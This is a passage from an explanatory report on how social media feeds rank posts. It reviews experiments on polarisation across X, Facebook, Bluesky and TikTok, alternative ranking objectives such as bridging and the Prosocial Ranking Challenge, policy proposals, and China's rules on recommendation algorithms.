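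The same mechanism could explain the Meta result. People who had used Facebook's ranked feed for years would already have found many of their pages and groups through it, and would have kept them when Guess and colleagues changed the order of posts in their feeds. Nobody has tested this on Facebook. A test would require people who had never used the ranked feed, and few active users fit that description.

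### Warmth towards the other side

Affective polarisation didn't change in either experiment, but reordering a feed can change it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the order of posts within X's ranked feed. In summer 2024 they recruited Americans who identified with a party and whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic rules, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6 percent of what participants normally saw.

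After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and left other participants' feeds as they were. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics. After a week, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
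| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control group | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger, reported while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, reported while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to three or more years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but the margins of error are almost as large as the effects themselves. Oddly, a 23 percent increase in hostile posts changed warmth by about as much as removing nearly all of them. Perhaps a few extra attacks on the other side matter a great deal, or the estimates may be too rough to compare. The changes in anger and sadness no longer appeared in the survey at the end, and the researchers didn't check whether the change in warmth lasted.

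The size of the change to the feed helps explain why this experiment affected warmth when the others didn't. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things slightly, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for instance, it reduced incivility but increased political content. Piccardi and colleagues targeted only the posts they expected to matter, and removed most of them. The trial of five alternative rankers also reduced hostility, but only slightly.

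People's feelings in the moment are easier to change than their general attitudes. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, readers said posts in the ranked feed made them feel worse about the other side. But Gauthier and colleagues tested the same platform's ranked feed a few months later and found no change in affective polarisation.

All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals while everyone else's stayed the same, so they can't measure the effects of a ranker on what politicians post or which stories journalists pick up. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra argues that X matters more than its number of users suggests, because reporters and politicians carry its arguments into other media. If so, people's views might shift even if they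 never open the app, and an experiment wouldn't detect the shift because the control group would shift too.

### A feed built only for engagement

When a ranked feed changes attitudes, ranking by engagement may not be the cause. X's ranked feed also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, applies safety rules and reflects its owner's other preferences. Researchers can isolate the effect of ranking by engagement by writing the ranker themselves, which Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders do.

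William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to them for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was reverse-chronological, and one reduced the influence of people who post constantly. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that, after the election, expressions of moral outrage were nearly 80 percent more common in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one. Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Brady's business school, reports in *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that political posts were 57 percent more common.

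The engagement-based feed also changed how people saw others. They overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party. They also thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was, which surprised the researchers. Brady suggests that toxic posts often start fights, and that people who see the fights conclude that others disapprove. (A quotation in Northwestern University's article gives the opposite direction, but it is probably a slip, because seeing more toxic posts and thinking them more acceptable would not have been a surprise.)

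Participants' own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly. According to notes on the paper, also titled *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the researchers didn't detect participants' positions on issues becoming more extreme either. Over eight weeks, the feed changed participants' beliefs about their fellow users more clearly than their beliefs about politics. That could matter later, since people who think the other side is hated may be less willing to speak up for it.

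According to the same notes, only 13.6 percent of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5 percent produced three-quarters of that engagement. A ranker that learns from engagement therefore gets most of its evidence about toxic posts from these few people, which helps explain how a feed can fill up with posts that most of its readers ignore.

People using the third feed saw less outrage than those using the engagement-based one, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. Kellogg Insight stresses that the third feed did not evaluate content, but Northwestern University says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If the second description is right, the feed was designed to produce part of the fall in toxicity.

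This is the best evidence that ranking by engagement, without any political aim, promotes outrage and political content. But it comes from a network whose users lean left, and the ranker imitates those of larger platforms without their data.

### Was X's conservative shift a by-product of engagement?

Posts in X's ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so the ranker was favouring popular posts. The data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the political effect was a by-product of X promoting whatever got attention, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be more conservative content.

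An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues gives this some support. It found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Musk's preferences therefore can't be the whole explanation, but they could have added to the effect. Gauthier and colleagues' own experiment compared X's entire ranked feed with a chronological one, so it can't show whether the ranked feed contained fewer posts from news organisations because people engage less with them or because X had decided to demote them.

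Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than milder ones. Ranking by engagement would therefore promote political posts but would not favour hostile ones over milder ones. Reducing hostile posts had no measurable effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted, so the company might lose little revenue by doing it.

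### Which politics TikTok shows

Audits of TikTok can test whether the feed treats both political sides alike, but they can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed, because their subjects are fake accounts. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 experiments with such accounts between April and November 2024. Each partisan account first watched up to 400 videos from channels on one side. For the next six days it watched whatever TikTok recommended, so its later behaviour couldn't steer the feed. Language models classified the videos from their transcripts.

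Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more content from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's account of the project, reports that Democratic accounts were shown attacks on their own party 14.2 percent of the time, and Republican accounts 5.8 percent. In a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their own side.

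Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 statistical models and found that likes, comments, shares and follower counts could not explain the skew. TikTok may still have been ranking by engagement, because public counts measure a video's overall popularity, not how a particular user is likely to respond to it. If people who watch Democratic videos also tend to watch attacks on Democrats to the end, perhaps out of indignation, ranking by engagement would show them more attacks even if TikTok had no political aim.

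The training videos weren't perfectly matched either. The Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders, who may attract a different audience. Ibrahim and colleagues could get English transcripts for only 23 percent of the recommended videos, although a sample of the others had a similar partisan mix.

A more recent audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found no such advantage for Republicans. It ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Unlike the accounts in the 2024 audit, these kept reacting to videos. If a language model judged that a video matched an account's assigned interest and stance, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Left-wing and right-wing accounts both received mostly videos from their own side, in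 similar numbers. Four accounts that showed equal interest in both sides received mainly left-leaning videos, and the share of these grew over nine days.

The audit also compared politics with topics that attract misinformation. Eight accounts per topic started with an interest in that topic alone, but also watched cooking videos whenever TikTok offered them. The table shows how many videos on the original topic each group received over 15 days.

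| Topic | Videos recommended |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Political videos soon made up 60 to 80 percent of the feed for accounts interested in politics and remained common throughout. Cooking videos eventually dominated the other accounts' feeds. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains the difference, because hashtags about vaccines are about as widely used as those about American politics. TikTok may be deliberately limiting topics that attract misinformation, putting safety ahead of engagement. But hashtag counts are a crude measure of how many suitable videos exist or how much people like watching them.

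The rightward skew in 2024 and the leftward skew in early 2026 fit ranking by engagement better than a fixed political preference at TikTok, because what people react to changes with the news. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may have caused the lean they found. TikTok could also have changed its ranking between the two audits. The audits also used different methods, one running on phones and the other relying on four accounts in a web browser, so the difference in their results may have nothing to do with politics.

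## Can another ranking objective do better, and at what cost?

Researchers have mostly compared engagement-based ranking with reverse-chronological order, but a company that wants a better feed can keep ranking posts by predicted responses and change which responses count. It also has a commercial reason to avoid chronological order. At the industry workshop that Milli and colleagues cite, several platforms described long-running experiments in which some users had a roughly chronological feed. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that these users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, even after months or years. On Twitter, users with such a feed saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day.

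### Predicting survey answers

The simplest change is to add to the ranking score a prediction of how the user would answer a question about the post, such as whether it was worth her time. In the earlier example using X's weights, a taunt scored 0.082 and a landscape photograph 0.068. Suppose a model predicts a 60 percent chance that the user would call the photograph worth her time, and a 40 percent chance for the taunt. If the company gives that prediction a weight of 0.1, the photograph ranks higher, with a score of 0.128 to the taunt's 0.122.

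Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such predictions. A model trained on the few people who answer predicts the answers of everyone else, but not very accurately. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, the model would correctly pick which of two posts a user would rate higher only 56 percent of the time. That is still useful when there are many posts to choose from, because the 10 percent of posts with the highest predictions would get ratings averaging about 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean.

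In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicting whether users would say they were "worth your time", which cut views of misinformation by 12 percent. The results of this approach depend heavily on the question, though. People may like a post without thinking it good for the world, and on five-point scales they rarely answer below 4. A company can also try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies demoting posts it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

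Buttons such as "see less" provide similar information without a survey, but on most platforms only a few percent of people use them. Some press them to hurt opponents, for instance by reporting posts they disagree with. Platforms respond by capping the effect of reports or by giving less weight to users who seem to abuse them.

### Rewarding return visits

A company could instead choose the weights that keep people coming back for months. Facebook once removed some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active, with views up about 0.4 percent, but after two years it was less active. YouTube saw the same pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had recovered and was rising after three months. Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before launch,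 which would have led to the wrong conclusion in both cases.

These results support the defenders' advice to measure engagement over longer periods. But a large feed's formula can contain hundreds of terms, and finding the best weight for each would take many long experiments. Reinforcement learning can search for good recommendations automatically. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019), for example, uses a reward that takes account of how soon users return. Such software may also learn to steer people's tastes.

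People also return out of impulse. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta, try to separate impulse from benefit by looking at when people return. They assume that a moreish session makes another visit likelier for a short time, while a session the user values on reflection has a smaller but longer-lasting effect. The rate at which a user opens the app at time *t* is then

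λ(*t*) = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁*s*) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂*s*))

Here μ is her usual rate, the sum runs over her past sessions, and *s* is the time since each one. α₁ and α₂ are the numbers of extra visits a session causes through impulse and lasting value, respectively. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how quickly each effect fades, and β₁ is larger.

Suppose one session is purely moreish and another purely valuable, and each causes 0.6 extra visits in the long run. If we invent decay rates of 2 a day for impulse and 0.1 a day for value, the extra visits from the moreish session come much sooner than those from the valuable one.

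| Extra visits caused directly by one session | First day | Days 2 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Moreish session | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Valuable session | 0.06 | 0.51 |

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a company with enough records of visits could recover both effects and rank by the lasting one. They tested the method only on simulated data. They also leave out long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning whatever their last visits were like. This gap is serious because the model would count a lasting habit as lasting value, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that a temporary change in phone use still affected people's habits six weeks later.

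*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) assumes that people's interest declines as they use an app, so a company can gain in the long run by suggesting breaks. This may be hard in practice, because the bedtime reminders that Luo and colleagues studied kept people up.

### What people would ideally read

For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked people directly about their aspirations. In a first study, 898 participants looked at 52 social media posts about news articles and rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

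The researchers then recommended one of the ten articles to each of 6,488 new participants. They chose the article either at random or with a model that predicted the participant's actual or ideal preference. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Participants had to read the recommended article even if they had chosen not to.

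| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (seven-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay 19 percent more a month for recommendations based on their ideals. These results are good evidence that clicks and reflective judgements can favour different articles, and that a model can learn to predict those judgements. They are weaker evidence that people were better off, because people answered minutes after reading a single article. Someone who has just read about saving money may say the article helped her simply because such articles are supposed to help.

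Nobody had to pay or come back, either. People might leave a feed of worthy articles they enjoy less for another app. In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, leaving made people worse off when the alternatives were bad. Publishers could also game the objective by presenting gossip as self-improvement.

### Content that both sides value

Bridging favours content that people on different political sides value, or content with traits such as curiosity and compassion. Suppose Republicans would rate one post 5 out of 5 and Democrats would rate it 2, while both would rate another post 3. The first post has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But a bridging ranker can score each post by the lower of its two ratings, so the second post ranks higher, 3 against 2. X uses the same idea to select Community Notes, which add context to posts, by choosing notes that people who usually disagree with each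 other find helpful.

A company that ranks posts by approval across parties has to know or infer its users' politics, which many would rather keep private. People could also pose as political opponents to make a post look more widely liked. Ranking by traits such as nuance avoids both problems but depends on software that recognises those traits. Stray and colleagues dropped a nuance classifier from their experiment because it mostly measured comment length.

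Two parties can also agree on something false. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested how different rankings affect both agreement and accuracy. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short posts arguing about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs before and after reading a feed of three posts.

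One group saw posts that their own political side had approved of, a method the researchers call personalised engagement-based ranking. Its members rated their posts favourably but ended up with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than people given any other feed, including a random one. Bridging increased agreement on some topics. "Intelligence-based" ranking, which picks posts expected to make a group's answers more accurate, helped most on topics with a correct answer. Burton and colleagues say their results only partly support either method. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), results varied a lot between topics and neither method was always best.

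The experiment is better evidence about sorting people by politics than about engagement, because it gave people posts that their side had voted for, not posts predicted from their own clicks. The simulations by D'Ignazi and colleagues support the same conclusion. A real platform would also struggle to rank by accuracy, because nobody can supply correct answers to train on for most political questions.

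### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The six-month trial by Stray and colleagues, which found no effect on well-being, tested five alternative rankers. The researchers chose three through a competition and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied them to participants' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, while a control group kept the usual ranking. The table shows the effects, with an asterisk for those that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

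| Ranker | Change to the feed | Affective polarisation (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Use of all three platforms (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with traits such as compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.06 |
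| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes about each party | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.30* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.03 |
| All five | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.19 |

Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 SD overall. As part of this, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party, which averaged about 40 degrees on a 100-point scale, fell by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare the change to undoing two and a half years of rising hostility in the United States. However, the 1.5-degree fall is significant only at the 10 percent level, and part of it came from people feeling cooler towards their own side.

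Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general, but Add News didn't improve their knowledge of the news. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the fall in the index of reported experiences, which combined upsetting or harmful posts with useful information and meaningful connections. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests that seeing more news about the other side may be unpleasant, and notes that it hadn't first refined the rankers by testing them on users.

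The rankers' effect on time spent varied by platform, although the paper's title says that they reduced polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". People spent 0.32 minutes a day longer on X (about 11 percent), but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook (7 percent) and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit (11 percent). Across the three platforms the estimated loss was about 2 percent, with a margin of error from a loss of nearly 5 percent to a very small gain. For comparison, 60 days of improvements to Netflix's recommender raised viewing by 0.37 percent. Facebook would probably regard a 7 percent loss of time as a sacrifice, even though likes, comments and other actions didn't fall overall.

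The headline figures for time also seem to describe only two of the five rankers. The paper's supplement gives almost exactly the same estimates for the two Uprank rankers as for all five. This is probably because the analysis matches people by date and by days since their treatment began, and the control group's assigned start date fits only the Uprank rankers, which started a month before the others. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a rise of 0.13 minutes on X, not 0.32, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute.

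The title best fits Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which reduced polarisation without a detectable change in total use or in people's reported experiences. However, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed the first survey, and only 3,739 answered the last one. People left the treated and control groups at similar rates, so attrition probably didn't produce the result, but it did make the result less precise. The true fall in polarisation could be anything from almost nothing to 0.05 SD. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before treatment, the estimated fall was 0.015 SD and not significant.

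The treatment was also small. Just over half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded under nine minutes a day on the three platforms, partly because it couldn't run on their phones. Stray and colleagues therefore expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranker for everyone. They add that less polarised users would share less polarising posts, and that politicians and journalists would change what they write to rank well.

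This is plausible, but the experiment can't test it, and the drawbacks could grow too. If altered feeds make people's experiences slightly worse on a computer, they may do the same on a phone. Not everyone who writes for a new ranker will become more constructive, either. A sixth of the bridging score depends on whether a post tells a personal story, and people can make those up. Some of the team are now building recommenders for Bluesky, which would let people choose such feeds.

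### Publishing the objective and testing it for a year

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out how governments could require platforms to show that their feeds benefit users, without prescribing a ranking formula. A 16-member expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, including Stray and Narayanan, wrote the report. They reject a choice limited to today's feeds and the chronological feeds that some laws encourage, because chronological order rewards spam-like posting.

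They propose that platforms offer several recommenders, at least one of them designed for long-term value to users. Minors would get such a recommender by default, or an unpersonalised one if the platform didn't know enough about what benefits them. They recommend that adults outside the United States also get a long-term-value recommender by default.

Platforms would also have to publish the data and weights they use, how they measure long-term value, and how they judge the teams that design the feed. Publishing weights alone has limits. When X did so, outsiders misread them, and anyone seeking attention could see which actions to provoke. The measures used to judge teams may reveal more than the weights, because a team rewarded for how much people scroll this month will look for ways to increase scrolling whatever the ranking formula contains.

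The third proposal is for platforms to continuously run holdout experiments, in which some users don't receive design changes for at least 12 months. Platforms would publish the combined results, and independent auditors would check them. Experiments of this length would have detected the reversals at Facebook and YouTube. But like the experiments on political attitudes, they can't show how a ranker changes what people post.

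The proposals also leave platforms to decide what long-term value means. A company could choose retention, but users stay out of habit as well as because they benefit. Well-being would be closer to what critics care about, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A company could therefore publish many null results without showing that its feed was harmless. One platform at the workshop found narrower aims more practical. A platform can, for instance, reduce how often teenagers report unwanted contact from strangers, and an auditor could check whether that figure had fallen.

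## China: rules on what recommenders may optimise

The Chinese government limits what recommenders may do and also directs what they promote. The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Provisions), in force since 1 March 2022, ban recommenders that lead users into addiction or overspending and require companies to promote what the government calls mainstream values.

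Supporters of limits argue that companies profit from overuse and won't curb it voluntarily. The state magazine Beijing Review complains that companies have yet to internalise the principle of "tech for good". A company that gives up engagement may also lose users to a rival that doesn't, and a rule that binds both removes that risk.

One could argue for rules that also set a direction because feeds may change people's tastes. If they do, a company can't justify a feed merely by showing that it gives people what they now want, and somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues faced this problem when choosing a baseline for measuring preference shifts. In China, the state claims that decision. The danger is that it will favour changes that suit the government, whether or not users would want them on reflection.

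### What the Provisions require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Provisions with three other agencies. The Provisions cover feeds, search results, trending lists and the software that assigns work to delivery riders. The table gives the articles that matter most for feeds, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The last column gives an example of how a video app might comply.

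| Article | Requirement | What a video app might do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 11 | Promote "mainstream value orientations", especially on front pages and trending lists | Have staff select or boost suitable items |
| 8 | Set up no models that lead users to addiction or excessive consumption, and check models and their results regularly | Review what the ranker rewards and how people use the feed |
| 10 | Record no unlawful or harmful keywords among a user's interests | Screen the list of possible interests |
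| 17 | Let users turn personalisation off, and choose or delete the tags attached to them | Add a switch and an editable list of interests |
| 18 | Do not use recommendations to lead minors to online addiction, or push content that may harm them | Build a separate version for minors |
| 24 | File the algorithm with the regulator | Submit a description and a self-assessment |

Articles 10 and 17 deal directly with inferred preferences. Companies attach tags, such as "true crime", to users based on their behaviour. Article 17 entitles a user to delete a tag, for example because she doesn't endorse the habit behind it.

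This works well for a recommender that matches labelled users with labelled videos. But TikTok's sister app Douyin has a public demonstration of its recommender that includes a two-tower model, which represents tastes as unlabelled numbers (Huanqiu, *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示*). In the earlier example, the recommender inferred Ana's taste for true crime from the baking and football videos she watched, so she had no crime tag to delete, and deleting one wouldn't have changed her embedding. To respect her wishes, the company would need a further step, such as lowering the scores of crime videos after the model has made its predictions. The Provisions don't specify what should happen to a preference that exists only as numbers.

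Article 10 protects users less than it may seem to. A draft had also barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but DigiChina notes that the final version dropped those words. The article therefore stops an app from recording an interest in banned material, but not from labelling someone on the basis of a prejudiced guess. (China's Personal Information Protection Law has separate rules on sensitive data.)

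### Turning personalisation off

When a user switches personalisation off, the app should stop using their characteristics altogether, so the switch doesn't depend on tags. The European Union gives users of the largest platforms a similar right. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* translates a March 2022 essay by Xiong Jie, an IT professional who tried the new switches as the Provisions took effect. Xiong welcomed the rules but had trouble finding the switches in several major apps, even when looking for them. Xiong suggests requiring companies to get express permission before personalising a feed, so that users who do nothing get one that isn't personalised.

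Xiong also found that the question-and-answer site Zhihu became much worse with personalisation off. Its main recommendation page showed no more than three new items each day, showed some items twice, and never showed posts from the site's list of popular topics. Xiong suspected that Zhihu was trying to make users turn personalisation back on.

This may weaken the defenders' argument that the three Chinese users who restored personalisation made an informed choice. If an app's only alternative is a neglected feed, returning to the personalised one shows only that users prefer it to the neglected one. Xiong tested Zhihu in the first days of the rules, so its unpersonalised feed may have improved since, and the three users may have been using other apps. A fair test of whether users prefer personalisation would still need a well-made unpersonalised feed.

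### How would anyone know that a feed is addictive?

Article 8 doesn't define addiction or set a time limit. A company could respond by adding break reminders, switching off autoplay or giving watch time less weight, but the article doesn't specify which of these would be enough.

Viewing records alone may not reveal a violation. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a feed that exploits Ana's impulses can produce the same session lengths as one that serves her well. User surveys or trials of break reminders would help, and the regulator has grounds to ask for them because Article 8 requires companies to check the results of their algorithms.

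Xiong expected audits to be hard to verify because a recommender's effects show up only in statistics, over long periods and large numbers of users. A company could skip the audit or do it badly without anyone noticing, whereas everyone can see that moderation has failed when a banned post appears online.

Soon after the Provisions took effect, celebrity bedtime reminders on a Chinese platform backfired, even though the measure was sincere. A regulator that checked only whether the platform reminded people to sleep would have judged it compliant.

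The fines in the Provisions are small. If a company refuses to correct a violation of Article 8, 10 or 17, or the case is serious, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). Regulators must also order it to suspend updates for a time, which would cost the operator of a large feed far more than the fine. Regulators also influence companies informally. According to *Beijing's internet censors have a new target* (Lim, 2024), officials routinely tell technology companies to change their practices, for example by suppressing overly materialistic posts.

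### The algorithm registry

A company must file a service's algorithm with the regulator within 10 working days of launch if the service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The company submits its name, the type of algorithm, where it uses the algorithm, a self-assessment, and the information it intends to publish. If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display in its app with a link to the published information.

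A filing number therefore means only that the paperwork was complete, not that the feed is safe. Article 24 doesn't mention the weights in a ranking formula, and a register of them would be hard to keep current if other platforms change theirs as often as X does. The regulator can still learn more than the public, because companies must give it data and technical help during inspections.

Zhang, Yan and Zhang (2024), in *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？*, argue that filing and transparency have both run into difficulties, and that regulators do not need to see inside the software. They recorded what recommenders showed from a user's point of view and found measurable differences in the results. They propose that regulators run such tests on many platforms to infer how the recommenders behave, as researchers elsewhere have done with sock-puppet audits.

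The filing requirement also shows that the government was worried about services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. It applies to those services, so a shopping app wouldn't have to file just because its customers found it hard to stop using.

### Protecting users and directing opinion

Zhuang Rongwen, who signed the Provisions as head of the CAC, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. In an article translated by Cowhig (2026), he reports that between 2021 and 2025 the authorities ran more than 60 campaigns called Qinglang ("Clean and Clear"), in which they removed 828 million items of "illegal and undesirable information" and acted against 170 million accounts. Regulators use the same name for their campaigns on recommendation algorithms.

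The two purposes mix closely in Articles 11 and 14. Article 14 forbids companies to hide information or manipulate trending lists to influence public opinion. This can protect users, for example from a company that sells places on a list they believe to be genuine. But Article 11 requires companies to set up manual intervention and fill the same lists with content that fits mainstream values. Companies therefore have to steer opinion for the state, though they may not do so for their own purposes.

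Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, has described how it does this. *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (Li, Lei and Zhou, 2025) reports a speech by Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, at an event organised by a bureau of the CAC. Media organisations can give their Weibo posts labels such as "original", "official response" or "themed propaganda", and Weibo gives extra weight to posts labelled as original. In the second half of 2024, media organisations hosted 90 percent more top-ten trending topics than in the first half. For 2024 as a whole, 96 percent of trending topics about current affairs came from the media.

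A chief executive speaking to regulators has reason to choose flattering figures, but it is clear that some publishers get a ranking bonus whether or not users want their posts. The bonus may push down rumours, but it may equally push down true reports that embarrass officials, since Article 13 lets companies carry news only from the range of organisations the state permits. A calmer feed on Weibo therefore wouldn't by itself be evidence that Weibo serves its users better.

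The user controls are easier to defend, because a person who turns off personalisation or deletes a tag benefits if the control works, whatever the government's motives were.

### The campaign against information cocoons

The CAC ran its first campaign to enforce the Provisions in 2022, inspecting large platforms. A second began in November 2024 and targeted "information cocoons". Xiong traces the term to *Infotopia*, a 2006 book in which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who pick only information that pleases them end up wrapped in it like silkworms. A recommender may reinforce this by learning what pleases them. The lawyer Cai, in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, likewise attributes repetitive feeds partly to users' psychology.

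Companies had until the end of 2024 to inspect themselves. The authorities would review the results in January 2025 and could demand further changes by 14 February. Besides repetitive feeds and overuse, the campaign covered manipulated trending lists, price discrimination and the treatment of gig workers. According to Cai, the checklist for repetitive feeds and overuse asked how users could choose their interests, how the company managed tags, how well its measures against addiction worked, and how it protected personal information. Asking how well measures work is better than asking only whether they exist, but companies would make the first assessment themselves.

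In the state-run China Daily article *Campaign launched to tackle issue of algorithms*, Jiang (2024) reports that internet users welcomed the campaign after long complaining about repetitive recommendations. Foreign coverage was more sceptical. Dobberstein pointed out in the technology site The Register that opposing echo chambers didn't mean the Communist Party would now tolerate dissent. A feed can show more varied hobbies, music and regional cooking while staying uniform about politics.

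The platforms responded mostly with new controls. Douyin added a page where users can see what they recently watched and adjust their preferences, as Dou (2025) reports in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*. This could help Ana if she hasn't noticed how much crime she watches. Xiaohongshu, a social and shopping app, added a similar tool and an "Explore More" button for users who want something different. Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili also changed features.

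Kuaishou went beyond controls by promising to promote trustworthy, high-quality videos in 2025 with 1 billion yuan in cash and traffic worth 100 billion yuan ($13.6 billion), according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site. Traffic means views that Kuaishou directs to chosen creators. Kuaishou called the plan a "positive algorithm", which is close to the language of Article 6.

Several companies also explained their recommenders to the public. Douyin opened a website about its algorithm in March 2025. A demonstration on the site lets visitors move a slider that adds random variation to a list of videos. The site had over two million visits in less than a year, a small number for an app of Douyin's size. Wang (2025), in *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*, reports that disclosure may also challenge some platforms' business models.

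The campaign's aims of widening feeds and reducing overuse may conflict. If an "Explore More" button uncovers tastes that the recommender had missed, as the bedtime reminders seem to have done, Ana's feed will become more varied and she may spend longer on it. If her feed stays narrow, she may get bored and stop sooner. A regulator that wants more variety and less use has to measure each separately.

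In May 2025 the CAC said that the campaign had achieved some results but that feeds still fell short of what the public expected. It cited poor recommendations and controls that didn't work well enough, and promised regular inspections.

Similar complaints continued the following year. In *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”*, a September commentary in the newspaper Guangming Daily, Wang and Zhang (2026) say that hardly anyone uses apps' "cocoon-breaking" controls because the apps put them deep in the settings and almost never advertise them. They add that the feed of someone who does use the controls soon narrows again unless that person responds strongly to the new material. TikTok's "Not Interested" button showed a similar weakness in some tests. But Wang and Zhang give no figures and don't say how they tested the controls.

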